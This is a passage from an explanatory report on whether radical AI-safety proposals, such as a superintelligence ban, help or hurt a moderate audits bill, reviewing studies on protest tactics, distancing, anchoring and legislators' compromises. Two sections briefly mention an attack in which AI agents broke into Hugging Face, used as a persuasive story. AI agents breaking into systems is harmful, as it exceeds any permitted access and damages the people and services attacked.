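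Radical tactics did not change answers about animal rights, and the researchers found no evidence that the tactics lowered support for climate policies. The researchers present this as good news, since a moderate group could gain supporters without the cause losing any. It is less good for someone trying to pass a law. On this evidence, a blockade of a data centre might improve the House member's opinion of the Alliance for Secure AI without changing her opinion of the shutdown requirement.

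The moderate group's popularity could still help indirectly, for example if a policymaker agrees to a meeting she would otherwise have declined. The questions about wider goals may also have missed a change in support for specific proposals. Participants did not rate a specific bill sponsored by the moderate group, which would have been the closest equivalent to audits.

### Vegetarian students and a blocked motorway

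Other evidence on radical tactics is mixed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had participants read invented newspaper articles about movements that were entirely peaceful, entirely violent, or made up of a peaceful group and a violent one. One experiment, with 485 participants, was about a campaign against a British university's decision to offer less sustainable food. The other, with 455 participants, was about opponents of fracking in the United States.

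In the British story, the peaceful group held a demonstration and emailed staff and students. The violent group harassed people who ignored its petition, and its demonstration injured a security guard. Both groups wanted the same thing from the university, so only their tactics differed. Support for the peaceful group averaged 4.12 out of 7 when the other group was violent and 3.36 when both were peaceful. The difference of 0.50 standard deviations is more than three times the effect in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues.

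In the fracking story, including both radical and moderate groups lowered support for the radicals and did not raise it for the moderates. People who sympathised with the movement's cause also reacted more strongly to its tactics. If that holds for AI, violent protest would change the opinions of legislators who already worry about AI more than those of legislators who don't, and moderate groups mostly need the support of legislators who don't.

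*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025, self-published) repeated the university experiment and did not find the larger effect. It compared the two conditions in which the main group was peaceful. Among 127 American participants, the violent group's presence changed support for the peaceful one by a negligible 0.03 standard deviations (P = 0.86). Participants did see the violent group as more radical, so the article had worked as intended.

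Kane planned for a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.50 about 80% of the time. His result suggests the effect is smaller than that, since the plausible range runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.4. An effect of 0.14 falls within that range, but detecting it with the same reliability would take about 1,600 participants. Kane also notes that his sample was less conservative and less female than the original. The 0.50 estimate was probably too high, and the smaller figure from the larger experiments is probably the better guide.

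These participants all read about fictional groups, but another study looked at real ones. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation.

This study is closer to real politics than one using an invented newspaper article, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. People were not randomly assigned to hear about the blockade, and there was no comparable group that had not heard the news. Someone who started paying more attention to the climate that month for another reason could have noticed both organisations.

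### Do the experiments contradict each other?

Simonovits found that extreme policies increase support for moderate ones without any radical tactics. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics increase support for a moderate group, but that radical demands don't reliably do so. A proposed superintelligence ban is both an extreme policy and a radical demand, so the two sets of results appear to predict different effects on support for the audits bill.

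Perhaps people judge policies and groups differently. A policy is only its content, so an extreme alternative can easily change how people see it. When people judge a group, they also consider what its members do. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the general public gives more weight to a group's actions than to its stated aims, because a group can tailor those aims to make a good impression. If so, the proposed ban would help the audits bill but do little for the Alliance for Secure AI.

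The Israeli experiments count somewhat against this explanation. They found that candidates and parties looked more centrist next to a more extreme one, even though candidates and parties are not policies. The explanation could still be right if the more extreme option changed only where voters placed a party, not how much they supported it. Waismel-Manor and Simonovits did not test this.

Another possible explanation is that the studies used different comparison conditions. Simonovits compared people who saw an extra option with people who didn't. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, everyone read about a moderate group and a second group, and the conditions differed only in how radical the second group was. People saw even the second group's "moderate" demand, to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings within 15 years, as fairly radical. They rated it 40 out of 100, compared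 with 66 for its demand to end fossil fuels within a year and only about 21 for the moderate group's demands. The moderate group may therefore have benefited from contrast in every condition, which would leave little for the more radical demand to add.

For tactics, however, participants gave the other group's peaceful tactics a 26, not far above the moderate group's, and its violent tactics a 72. The animal rights ratings show the same pattern. Violence therefore introduced an extreme that had been missing, much as Simonovits did when he added open borders to a list. This is an inference from the averages, and the experiments were not designed to test it, but it is consistent with range-frequency theory. In the earlier example, adding a ban lowered the judged strictness of audits by 0.22, while making an existing ban twice as strict lowered it by only another 0.10.

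If this explanation is right, the first serious proposal for a ban would produce most of the increase in policymakers' acceptance of audits. Once they are used to hearing about a ban, an even harsher bill would add little. The Sanders–Casar bill would then have less effect on a legislator who had followed calls for a pause for years than on one who had never heard of them.

The studies also differed in whether participants saw the options together. Simonovits's participants considered their options as one set, which makes comparison almost unavoidable. Simpson and colleagues described one group, checked that participants had understood the description, asked for ratings, and only then described the other. Perhaps a radical demand helps only if people see it next to the moderate one. If so, a staff memo listing the ban and the audits bill together would help the audits bill more than two news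 stories a month apart would. But Parducci's experiment on faces suggests the opposite, since it found contrast only when people saw the faces in sequence.

Finally, choices are a more sensitive measure than ratings. A person who is almost indifferent between two policies can switch her choice after a slight change in how she sees one of them, even if her rating of that policy barely changes. If this explains the conflict, a proposed ban would affect which bill a committee advances more than how favorably its members speak of audits.

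Several of these explanations could be true together. The one based on comparison conditions has the most support from the published numbers, and the distinction between policies and groups looks weaker than it first appears. An experiment could test these explanations by showing some people only an audits bill, others the same bill with a licensing proposal, and others the same bill with a ban. It could attribute the additional proposal to an advocacy group for half of the participants, and ask everyone about both the audits bill and the moderate group behind it. If policies and groups work differently, the ban should raise support for the bill but not for the group. If the effect comes mainly from adding an extreme proposal where there was none, adding the licensing proposal should raise support more than replacing it with a ban.

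### Messages about AI

None of the experiments above involved AI. Message tests have, but they address a different question. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened to it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) lists six measures that the messages promoted, including government testing of AI systems, incident reporting, a "kill switch" and tighter export controls on chips. The six did not include a pause or a ban.

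In the July round, participants supported the six measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The messages cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to raise that worry. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect.

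That comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. The two rounds took place weeks apart, and the script changed in other ways. For example, the later version replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. The Hugging Face story may well explain the difference, but the tests can't separate its effect from those of the other changes. Even if it does, a frightening event gives people a direct reason to want regulation, whereas a radical proposal is supposed to help by changing what they compare regulation with.

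These participants already supported the milder measures without hearing about a ban, so contrast with a ban could add little support. Conservatives were also more receptive to the specific measures than to the idea of "more regulation". This fits the inclusion/exclusion model and suggests that a group seeking conservative votes might gain more from describing specific measures than from having someone else demand a ban.

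## What turns a helpful effect into a harmful one?

In experiments so far, radical groups and proposals have mostly helped moderates, but only a little, so it may not take much to cancel or reverse the gain. A House member's reaction to audits may depend on what moderate groups say about the ban, how opponents present it, how its supporters behave and argue, and how long ago she heard about it. Researchers have studied each of these influences, but mostly with members of the public and mostly on climate change. None of the studies in this section involved AI legislation.

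### Do the moderates reject the radicals?

*They're going too far* (Köhler, Fian and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of distancing in a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults who were not activists. It adapted its materials from the climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues. Participants read about two groups. KlimaJetzt ("ClimateNow") used either moderate or radical tactics. KlimaAlarm ("ClimateAlert") was always moderate, and either endorsed KlimaJetzt's actions or distanced itself from them.

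| Average rating of KlimaAlarm | KlimaJetzt moderate, KlimaAlarm endorses | KlimaJetzt moderate, KlimaAlarm distances | KlimaJetzt radical, KlimaAlarm endorses | KlimaJetzt radical, KlimaAlarm distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 3.84 | 3.72 | 3.96 | 4.60 |
| Willingness to act for it | 3.43 | 3.41 | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| Warmth | 4.43 | 4.05 | 4.61 | 5.16 |
| How much support it seems to have from others | 4.25 | 4.11 | 4.81 | 5.05 |

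When KlimaAlarm distanced itself from KlimaJetzt, KlimaJetzt's radical tactics raised support for KlimaAlarm by 0.48 standard deviations, more than three times the gain that Simpson and colleagues found. When KlimaAlarm endorsed KlimaJetzt, the gain was 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. Endorsing the radicals removed the moderate group's advantage, but didn't leave it with less support than if KlimaJetzt had been moderate too.

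The researchers' statistical analysis fits Simpson and colleagues' explanation that people identify more with a group that looks less radical, and so support it more. Both analyses share a weakness, though, because neither study manipulated how much people identified with the group.

The study first appeared as a preprint. The journal *Communications Psychology* has since published it, according to Fian's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026).

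KlimaAlarm always took a side on the radicals, but a real organisation can stay silent. Simpson and colleagues did not vary the moderate group's view of the radicals, and the gain they found, 0.14, lies between the two Austrian figures. Perhaps silence has an intermediate effect, though the studies took place in different countries. The Alliance for Secure AI's mild response to the Sanders–Casar bill also fell between the two sides.

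The benefit of distancing is less clear when the radicals behave conventionally, as Sanders and Casar did. When KlimaJetzt used moderate tactics, distancing did not increase support for KlimaAlarm and made KlimaAlarm seem less warm. A moderate AI group that attacked the sponsors of an ordinary bill might likewise seem unfriendly without gaining support. But the Austrian experiment varied KlimaJetzt's tactics, not its demands, so it doesn't show whether rejecting a radical demand has the same effect as rejecting radical tactics.

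### What does distancing cost?

Even if distancing helps the audits bill, it may hurt the ban. A legislator who hears AI safety groups criticise the ban has a good excuse to dismiss it. The Austrian experiment doesn't show how much such criticism reduces support for the radical side. Radical tactics cut support for KlimaJetzt from 3.38 to 2.13, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of KlimaAlarm's criticism.

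Whether distancing is worthwhile depends on how much a group values the ban compared with audits. Suppose, with invented figures, that distancing raises the chance of passing audits from 30% to 35% and lowers the chance of an eventual ban from 2% to 1%. The group gains five percentage points on audits and loses one on the ban, so distancing is worthwhile if it values the ban less than five times as much as audits. Someone who thinks that audits would prevent a few accidents, while a ban would prevent human extinction, will value the ban far more than five times as much.

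A group that wants only audits has less to lose by criticizing the ban, but doing so can still hurt it. If its criticism helps push the ban off the agenda, legislators will no longer compare audits with the ban. The group may also need votes from legislators who support the ban, and criticizing their bill makes those votes harder to win.

Criticising radicals' actions rather than their aims might have fewer drawbacks. A moderate group could condemn a blockade without saying anything against a ban. KlimaAlarm similarly distanced itself from KlimaJetzt's actions. This approach doesn't help with the Sanders–Casar bill, because nobody needs to condemn the act of introducing a bill.

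### Can opponents tie the two together?

Opponents of audits can describe them as the first stage of the ban, so that anyone who dislikes the ban will dislike audits too.

In *When Demand for Change Backfires*, Rhein tested something close to this in a survey experiment with 3,200 people in Germany. Participants first said which party they considered the most radical on climate protection. Later, everyone received the same information about a climate policy for buildings, but one group also received a statement linking the policy to that party. The statement significantly reduced support for the policy.

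The loss was largest among people with no clear feelings about the party, so dislike of the party can't be the whole explanation. People mainly became less convinced that the policy had broad support in society, while their views on whether it would work in the long run barely changed. Concern that the policy was impractical rose mostly among people who already disliked the party.

This experiment is more relevant to audits than most research on protest, because it measured support for a policy rather than for a group. But the control group saw no party label, so linking the policy to a moderate party might also have reduced support. In that case, the party's radical reputation would explain only part of the loss. The experiment also linked the policy to a party with a radical reputation, whereas opponents of audits would link audits to a radical proposal.

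The Austrian and German results together suggest that the effect depends on whether people see a radical as separate from a moderate measure or as one of its backers. In Austria, radical tactics by KlimaJetzt made people think that KlimaAlarm had more support from others, while in Germany, tying a policy to a radical party made people think the policy had less. The audits bill might therefore benefit from news about the superintelligence ban but lose support if people come to see the bill as Bernie Sanders's idea.

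If perceived backing is what matters, sponsors of the audits bill could answer their opponents by showing who else supports it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors from both parties help with this, but they may help less if opponents can quote supporters of the ban calling audits a good start.

The German result may overstate the danger in Congress. Participants learned little about the policy besides the label, whereas a legislator can ask her staff what the bill contains and who wrote it. She also probably has clear feelings about Bernie Sanders, and the participants who lost the most enthusiasm were those without clear feelings.

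### How long does the effect last?

Simpson and colleagues suspect that contrast gives way to blending over time. A direct test would randomly vary the delay between hearing about the radical group and hearing about the moderate one. The closest evidence comes from German news coverage, where months or years of reporting can accumulate.

*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined news coverage of two climate groups from 2018 to 2023. Fridays for Future mostly held authorised demonstrations. Last Generation, which began blocking roads in January 2022, also vandalised buildings and artworks. The researchers collected 2,376 articles from eight news outlets and 225,121 reader comments. They used a language model to rate each text's attitude to Fridays for Future on a five-point scale, after checking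 a sample of its ratings against ratings by three people.

Attitudes to Fridays for Future could have changed for many reasons unrelated to Last Generation, so the researchers compared what happened after coverage of Last Generation with what happened after coverage of Fridays for Future. They counted a radical flank effect only if the two differed.

Within 30 days, the odds that a news article would take a more favourable view of Fridays for Future were 20% higher for every ten earlier articles about the radical group Last Generation than for every ten about Fridays for Future itself. Articles became less favourable to Fridays for Future after heavy coverage of that group and stayed about as favourable as before after coverage of Last Generation, so the difference may have arisen because journalists were tiring of the moderates.

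Readers reacted differently depending on the newspaper. The comments came from *Die Zeit*, which leans left, and *Die Welt*, which leans right.

| Change in the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future | *Die Zeit* (left-leaning) | *Die Welt* (right-leaning) |
|---|---|---|
| Per ten recent articles about Last Generation | +7% | −5% |
| Per ten recent articles about Fridays for Future | −10% | +4% |

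These changes are small. If 40% of comments were favourable, raising the odds by 7% would bring the share to just under 42%.

Coverage of Last Generation did not benefit Fridays for Future in the long term. News articles showed no long-term radical flank effect. In comments at *Die Zeit*, the odds of a more favourable view rose by 14% for every 100 articles about Fridays for Future, but by only 7% for every 100 about Last Generation. At *Die Welt*, attitudes worsened as coverage accumulated, whichever group it was about.

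This partly supports the suspicion, because the benefit disappeared over time and became a relative disadvantage among left-leaning readers. But Mayrhofer and colleagues measured how much coverage appeared, not how long any reader waited between hearing about the two groups. Nobody randomly assigned the coverage, so other events could explain some of the changes. People motivated enough to write comments may also be more like activists than like ordinary readers.

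The difference between the two newspapers' readers may matter more for AI than the passage of time. If legislators react like these readers, news about a ban would improve the image of moderate groups among legislators already sympathetic to AI safety and damage it among sceptics. Moderates who need sceptics' votes would then lose more from the ban than the average effect across all legislators suggests. In a survey of the British public after the Just Stop Oil motorway blockade, greater awareness of the blockade also tended to go with lower support for climate policies among people who felt little connection to a moderate climate organisation.

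The harm may also fade. Mayrhofer and colleagues cite research on disruptive animal rights protests in which the immediate damage to public attitudes disappeared within months and could even reverse. If so, a moderate group hurt by a radical protest might do better to wait a few months before pressing for a vote.

### When do the radicals' losses spread to their allies?

Radicals often damage their own reputation, and Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff tried to explain why in *The Activist's Dilemma*. Their six experiments covered movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Extreme protest, which they defined as action that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, made people identify less with a movement. The dilemma is that such protest attracts attention and puts pressure on institutions but loses popular support.

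Nittle's article *The Activist's Dilemma* (2021), published by Stanford's business school, explains the proposed mechanism. People see threats and major disruption as immoral, so they feel less sympathy for the activists and stop identifying with the cause. Even people on the activists' side reacted this way. Conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic's entrance, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who stopped cars heading to one of his rallies.

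Activists may not expect extreme protest to reduce public support. In a pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use it, and they believed it would increase support. Moderates therefore can't assume that radicals will hold back to protect their own reputation.

Whether a radical group's actions hurt its moderate allies depends on what people blame. If they blame the group that blocked the road, a peaceful group may gain by comparison, as in Austria. If they blame the whole movement, every group in it loses support. They might also turn against the policy the activists want, which would be the worst outcome for an audits bill.

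*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* (Fuller et al., 2025), a preprint, reports the largest experiment on this question, a survey of a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. The experiment covered a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who learned of extreme protests were less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of both the activists and climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses were larger for more extreme protests. A more moderate climate group did not gain any support.

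In two other experiments, extreme protest tactics alienated people from the activists who used them, but the researchers found no evidence of lower support for the wider climate movement or for climate action. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes the experiments, one with 178 Australian psychology students and the other with 511 people in the United Kingdom. Some participants read about a peaceful rally, while others read about activists who blockaded property and defaced it with spray paint.

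*Out of the labs and into the streets*, an American experiment on protests involving scientists, compared a legal march with civil disobedience. Civil disobedience reduced support for the activists but did not change support for the policy they demanded, which was to stop drilling for new oil and gas.

The results may conflict less than they appear to. A sample of 8,001 can reveal a small loss of support that a sample of 511 would miss, and damaging infrastructure is more extreme than civil disobedience by scientists. It is well established that the activists lose support, but any loss of support for the policy is probably smaller and may appear only after severe tactics.

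Support for AI regulation could be more vulnerable to extreme protest than support for some of the issues in these experiments. According to Nittle, extreme protest is unlikely to change people's opinions on an issue they have long debated in moral terms, such as abortion. Few legislators have long-standing views on AI audits. If supporters of a ban turned violent, undecided legislators might form their first strong opinion of AI safety from news reports of the violence.

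The Sanders–Casar bill does not itself create this danger, because introducing a bill doesn't hurt anyone or block traffic. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical demands were unpopular, but they also did not make the moderate group less popular.

### Can an argument be so extreme that it backfires?

People sometimes move away from a view when they hear an exaggerated argument for it. Psychologists use this in a technique called *paradoxical thinking*. They present someone with an absurd version of what she already believes, hoping that she will reject it and soften her own position. AI safety advocates risk doing this by accident and putting off a legislator who already favours regulation.

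Daniella Yaffe, Omer Kochav and Uri Lifshin tested the technique on attitudes to prostitution in three experiments with 431 participants in total (summarised in Dolan, 2026, *The psychology of paradoxical thinking*). Everyone read the same facts about prostitution, including its psychological harms, but in articles that drew different conclusions. A moderately absurd article argued that prostitution should be allowed because it gives women a way to make easy money. A more extreme one argued that it should continue because men enjoy it. A third argued against prostitution because of the harm it causes.

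An argument can persuade one audience and backfire on another. In the first experiment, with 231 people, readers of the moderately absurd article viewed prostitution less favourably than readers of a neutral article or the direct argument against it. The extreme article had no reliable effect. In the second experiment, with 103 Israelis, the extreme article worked best. The researchers had not expected this, and were surprised by how many people accepted the easy-money argument.

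The second experiment had no neutral article, so it can't show whether the extreme article made people more negative than they would otherwise have been. The third, with 97 people, compared the extreme article only with the direct argument against prostitution. Readers who disagreed more strongly with the extreme article had less favourable attitudes to prostitution. But people who already opposed prostitution would disagree with an article defending it, so this is weak evidence that disagreeing changed anyone's mind.

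None of the absurd articles directly made people more willing to sign a petition to make prostitution illegal. The researchers found only an indirect link, in which less favourable attitudes predicted greater willingness to sign. A vote in Congress is more like signing a petition than like answering an attitude question, so these experiments give little reason to expect an exaggerated argument to change votes. Lifshin also warns that a message too moderate or too exaggerated for its audience may strengthen the attitude it was supposed to weaken.

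The absurd articles also differed from a proposed superintelligence ban because they gave a worse argument for a position, whereas a ban is a stronger policy. Both articles defended prostitution, but the extreme one gave a worse reason. The AI equivalent would be to demand audits on the grounds that every programmer is a potential mass murderer. A legislator who supports audits might be embarrassed to share a position with someone who said that. Most voters in the Data for Progress poll didn't consider a superintelligence ban absurd. The experiments are therefore more a reason to avoid silly arguments for regulation than to avoid radical proposals. How silly an argument sounds will also depend on who makes it and how much the listener has at stake.

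### Which conditions have the best evidence?

The predictions in the table concern support for a moderate group or measure. They all extrapolate to legislators and AI from findings about the public, mostly on climate change.

| Condition | Predicted effect on the moderate side | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moderates distance themselves from radical tactics | Helpful | Fairly good: a large preregistered experiment, but on support for a group rather than a policy |
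| Moderates endorse radical tactics | Little or none | Fairly good: the same experiment |
| Moderates distance themselves from a group that uses moderate tactics | No gain in support, and some loss of warmth | Moderate: the same experiment, which did not test radical demands |
| Opponents tie the moderate measure to radicals | Harmful | Moderate: a large experiment on a real type of policy, but without a moderate party for comparison |
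| Coverage of the radicals accumulates over months or years | A small benefit fades and may become a disadvantage | Weak to moderate: a large observational study of German media |
| The audience is already hostile to the cause | Harmful | Weak to moderate: comments at one German newspaper and a trend in a British survey |
| Radicals use tactics that people consider immoral | Harmful if people blame the movement or its policies | Good for the radicals' own loss, mixed for its spread to others |
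| Advocates use absurd arguments | Possibly harmful among people who already agree | Weak: three small experiments on prostitution with inconsistent results |

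## Do policymakers react as survey respondents do?

In experiments on decision-making, elected politicians make many of the same errors as other people. A proposed superintelligence ban could therefore change a House member's sense of how strict audits are, much as it would a voter's. Her vote on audits is harder to predict because, unlike survey participants, she has to think about primary voters, party leaders and donors. None of the studies in this section showed officials a radical proposal and then measured their support for a moderate one, so applying them to the audits bill requires inference.

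### Testing politicians

Politicians may be more strategic than citizens, but the kind of people who run for office, and the setting they work in, may also make some errors more common. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with non-politicians on a set of decision tasks. The politicians were at least as prone to error. They were more inclined to persist with a choice they had already invested in, and they stuck more firmly to a policy when the researchers presented it as the status quo. The wording of a risk strongly affected whether they took it, and they weighed the future differently from other people.

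These four findings include neither anchoring nor contrast. Attachment to the status quo is the closest to anchoring, since Bernecker estimated that anchoring could produce about half of the German public's attachment to existing spending levels. But a politician may also be attached to an existing policy because she voted for it.

A stronger attachment to the status quo would change which legislators a ban could win over. In the earlier example, a legislator chose audits or no law, whichever seemed closer to her own view, and a ban lowered the cut-off for choosing audits from 2.5 to 2. Suppose she also treats any change in the law as costing her one point on the scale. With her view at *x* and audits at *a*, she then chooses audits only if (*a* − *x*) + 1 is less than *x*, which means

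*x* > (*a* + 1)/2

When the ban makes audits seem to be at 4 instead of 5, the cut-off now falls from 3 to 2.5. A legislator at 2.2, who would have switched to audits in the earlier example, stays with no law, while one at 2.7 switches. The ban lowers the cut-off by half a point in both examples, so the number of votes it adds for audits depends on how many legislators are less than half a point below the old cut-off.

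Vis and Stolwijk's *In 'A League of Their Own?'* compares how 211 elected members of municipal councils and 260 students in the Netherlands responded to the same scenarios. The experiment was mainly about the *representativeness heuristic*, which is judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. In one task, participants read a description of a woman who sounded like a feminist, then ranked how likely she was to be a bank employee, active in the feminist movement, or both. Being both can't be more likely than being either one, but 72% of the politicians ranked it above at least one of them.

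| Task | Politicians | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the descriptions of the woman | Most made the error | Most made the error, perhaps slightly more often |
| Rate how important it is to deal with either 23 or 53 people causing a nuisance | About the same for both numbers | Slightly more important for 53 |
| Set a budget for dealing with them | About the same for both numbers | Higher for 53 |
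| Choose between a sure outcome and a gamble | 17 points more chose the gamble when it concerned losses rather than gains | 33 points more did so |
| Choose between two policies, with or without a decoy | The decoy didn't help the policy it was meant to help | The same |

The politicians were less sensitive than the students to whether a gamble concerned gains or losses, so experience in office may offer some protection against framing. They did worse on the budget task, the one most like their actual work. Vis and Stolwijk suggest that they thought about it less carefully because setting a budget was routine for them.

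Of these tasks, the decoy task is the closest to the question of whether proposing a ban makes audits more acceptable. Participants chose between hiring extra police and using council watchmen together with neighbourhood volunteers. Some also saw a third option, watchmen alone, meant to make watchmen with volunteers look better. It had no such effect on either group. Vis and Stolwijk say that the test may not have been sensitive enough, or that the effect may not apply to these policies. The decoy was also clearly inferior to watchmen with volunteers, whereas a ban is not clearly inferior to audits, so the result doesn't show whether politicians are drawn to a middle option.

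In the nuisance task, each politician saw only one of the two numbers, and the number made no difference to the budget. Yet when the researchers asked them whether 53 people should get a different budget from 23, they said yes. A legislator who reads only about audits may likewise have little sense of how strict they are until she can compare them with something else, such as a ban. The parallel is loose, though, since politicians may agree that a number should matter without changing a budget because of it.

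Vis and Stolwijk also describe Joshua Kertzer's meta-analysis of experiments run on both elites and ordinary people. The effects were usually similar in both groups. When the groups differed, they typically differed in their attitudes, mostly because the elites were older, better educated and more often male. Samples of politicians tend to be small, so researchers could have missed some real differences. Still, the meta-analysis makes it reasonable to use experiments on the public as a first guide to how legislators will perceive a bill.

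Legislators have staff and expert witnesses to inform them, but they don't necessarily use that information. *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites* (Cruz, 2025) reports preregistered survey experiments with elected officials in Chile, who consistently ignored statistics and relied more on anecdotes when they assessed policies, about as much as the general population did. If members of Congress do the same, the story of AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, which supporters of a ban and supporters of audits can both tell, may influence them more than an estimate of how often such attacks will happen.

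### Anchoring inside government

Direct tests of anchoring in government have used civil servants. *Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey experiment on performance ratings with 1,221 public managers and employees. The anchor was an employee's rating from the previous year, which can influence the new rating regardless of actual performance. The experiment found an anchoring effect, although its size differed from earlier findings. *Behavioral Public HR* (Cantarelli, Belle and Belardinelli, 2020) also studied public managers and employees and concluded that anchoring "severely biased" how they assessed their subordinates.

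So people who work in government can be anchored too. But last year's rating comes from the employer and uses the same scale as this year's, while a fine proposed by Bernie Sanders comes from a politician many of his colleagues oppose. The nearest equivalent in AI policy might be a committee aide who has to choose a penalty or a compute threshold with the Sanders–Casar bill's figures in front of her.

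Nagtegaal and colleagues also reduced anchoring with a simple technique called *consider the opposite*, in which participants look for reasons why their first judgement might be wrong. How well it worked seemed to depend on the context. In Congress, opponents of a bill supply such reasons unprompted. A hearing on a 20-year prison term would probably include a witness explaining why 20 years is absurd. Anchoring may therefore be weaker in a contested debate than in a survey where nobody argues against the number.

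### Voting against half a loaf

A sizeable minority of legislators don't support bills that would bring the law closer to what they want, although much of the case for a helpful effect assumes that legislators do. *Rejecting Compromise*, by Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong, studies *half-loaf* compromises, which are proposals that move policy part of the way to a legislator's preferred outcome.

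Such rejections are difficult to count in real votes, because a researcher would need to place the current policy, the proposal and each legislator's own preference on the same scale. *Why Do Legislators Reject ‘Half-Loaf’ Compromises?*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, describes a survey that avoided this problem by asking 257 state legislators about a hypothetical vote on their state's gas tax. Each considered a tax halfway between the current rate and the rate they preferred. For example, someone who wanted to raise a tax of 20 cents a gallon to 30 would have considered 25. Although the proposal was an improvement for all of them, 23% said they would vote no. Republicans and members of the majority party were more likely to do so. Across the researchers' surveys of state legislators and city officials, between 13% and 23% rejected half-loaf compromises.

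A legislator who wants licensing or a ban gets only part of what she is after from audits. The Sanders–Casar bill offers her all of it, which might make her less willing to settle for audits. Proposing a ban could then win votes for audits from legislators who are reluctant to regulate, but lose votes from those who are eager to.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an audits bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100. Forty members like audits best, 15 want something stricter and 45 want no law. If three of the 15 reject audits as too weak, the bill passes with 52 votes. Now someone proposes a ban. Two of the 45 come to accept audits because they seem moderate by contrast, but four more of the 15 hold out for the ban, and the bill fails with 50 votes. In the gas tax survey, some legislators rejected a proposal that gave them part of what they wanted, even though they hadn't just heard a more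 radical one. The survey doesn't show that hearing one would make more of them do so.

### Who punishes a compromise?

The main reason seems to be fear of voters. In their book chapter *Legislators Reject Half-Loaf Compromises Because They Fear Voter Retribution* (2020), Anderson and her co-authors estimate that believing voters are very likely to punish compromise makes state legislators 21% less likely to vote for a given compromise. But the legislators reported this belief themselves, and some who dislike compromise for other reasons may assume that their voters dislike it too.

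Another chapter, *Primary Voters as the Source of Punishment* (2020), compares general-election voters, primary voters and campaign donors. State legislators surveyed in person mostly feared the primary voters.

Legislators' fear of being punished for compromising is partly justified. In survey experiments on the public, Anderson and colleagues found that most voters, including most primary voters, reward a legislator for compromising. But voters in her own party's primary who oppose the particular compromise approve of her less and are less willing to vote for her. About a third of a legislator's primary voters were in this group. She may give them extra weight because they could be more politically active than other voters, and because a challenger can use a single legislative vote against her.

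A Democrat who votes for AI audits might face a challenger who says she settled for too little when a ban was on offer, while a Republican might face one who criticises her for regulating AI at all. The ban gives the Republican a defence that the Democrat lacks, because the Republican can say she chose a mild alternative to what Sanders wanted.

Publicity may make compromise harder. Anderson and colleagues asked some state legislators to imagine negotiating in a private meeting and others in a public one. Those who imagined the private meeting said they were more likely to compromise. If a proposed ban draws heavy press coverage to AI, quiet negotiations over audits may become more difficult.

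### How a stronger amendment sank a bill

In 2000, Chris Cannon, a conservative Republican congressman, introduced a bill to protect the San Rafael Swell, an area of canyons and ancient rock carvings in Utah. The bill would have ended oil and gas exploration there and closed some trails to off-highway vehicles. The Democratic administration's Interior Secretary had agreed to the plan, local officials supported it, and the bill passed its House committee on a voice vote.

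Some environmental groups opposed the bill because it didn't give the land full wilderness protection. Legislators who wanted more conservation proposed amendments to make it stricter. A moderate Republican, Sherwood Boehlert, kept offering milder substitutes to hold the agreement together, and one of them passed 212 to 211. When the House then adopted a ban on off-highway vehicles in some areas, without Boehlert's milder version, Cannon withdrew the bill. The area did not get wilderness protection until 2019.

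Anderson and colleagues present this as a case of legislators losing a compromise by pursuing everything they wanted. It also shows that a radical demand can harm a moderate bill without changing how anyone sees it. Because the stricter provisions became part of the bill, Cannon could no longer support the moderate version separately. Similarly, a legislator can vote for audits and against a ban on superintelligence if the two are in separate bills, but not if the ban is added to the audits bill as an amendment. Experiments that list policies side by side can't detect this kind of harm because they keep the options separate.

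### Engagement with AI policy material

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested how legislators respond to real messages about AI policy. Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some emails told a story, others gave expert information, and the control emails described the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers then counted how often offices clicked on links to further material and registered for or attended a webinar.

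Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. There was little difference between the two, or between the competition and ethics versions. Offices responded more in states with more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

The increases are relative to the control group. If 10 in every 100 offices had engaged with a control email, for instance, a 34% increase would bring that to between 13 and 14. Engagement also doesn't imply acceptance, since an aide may click on a link for a legislator who never sees it, and an opponent of regulation may attend a webinar to prepare her objections. The experiment shows that a small change in an email can attract a legislature's attention to AI policy, but not that anyone became more willing to vote for it. It also didn't compare radical proposals with moderate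 ones.

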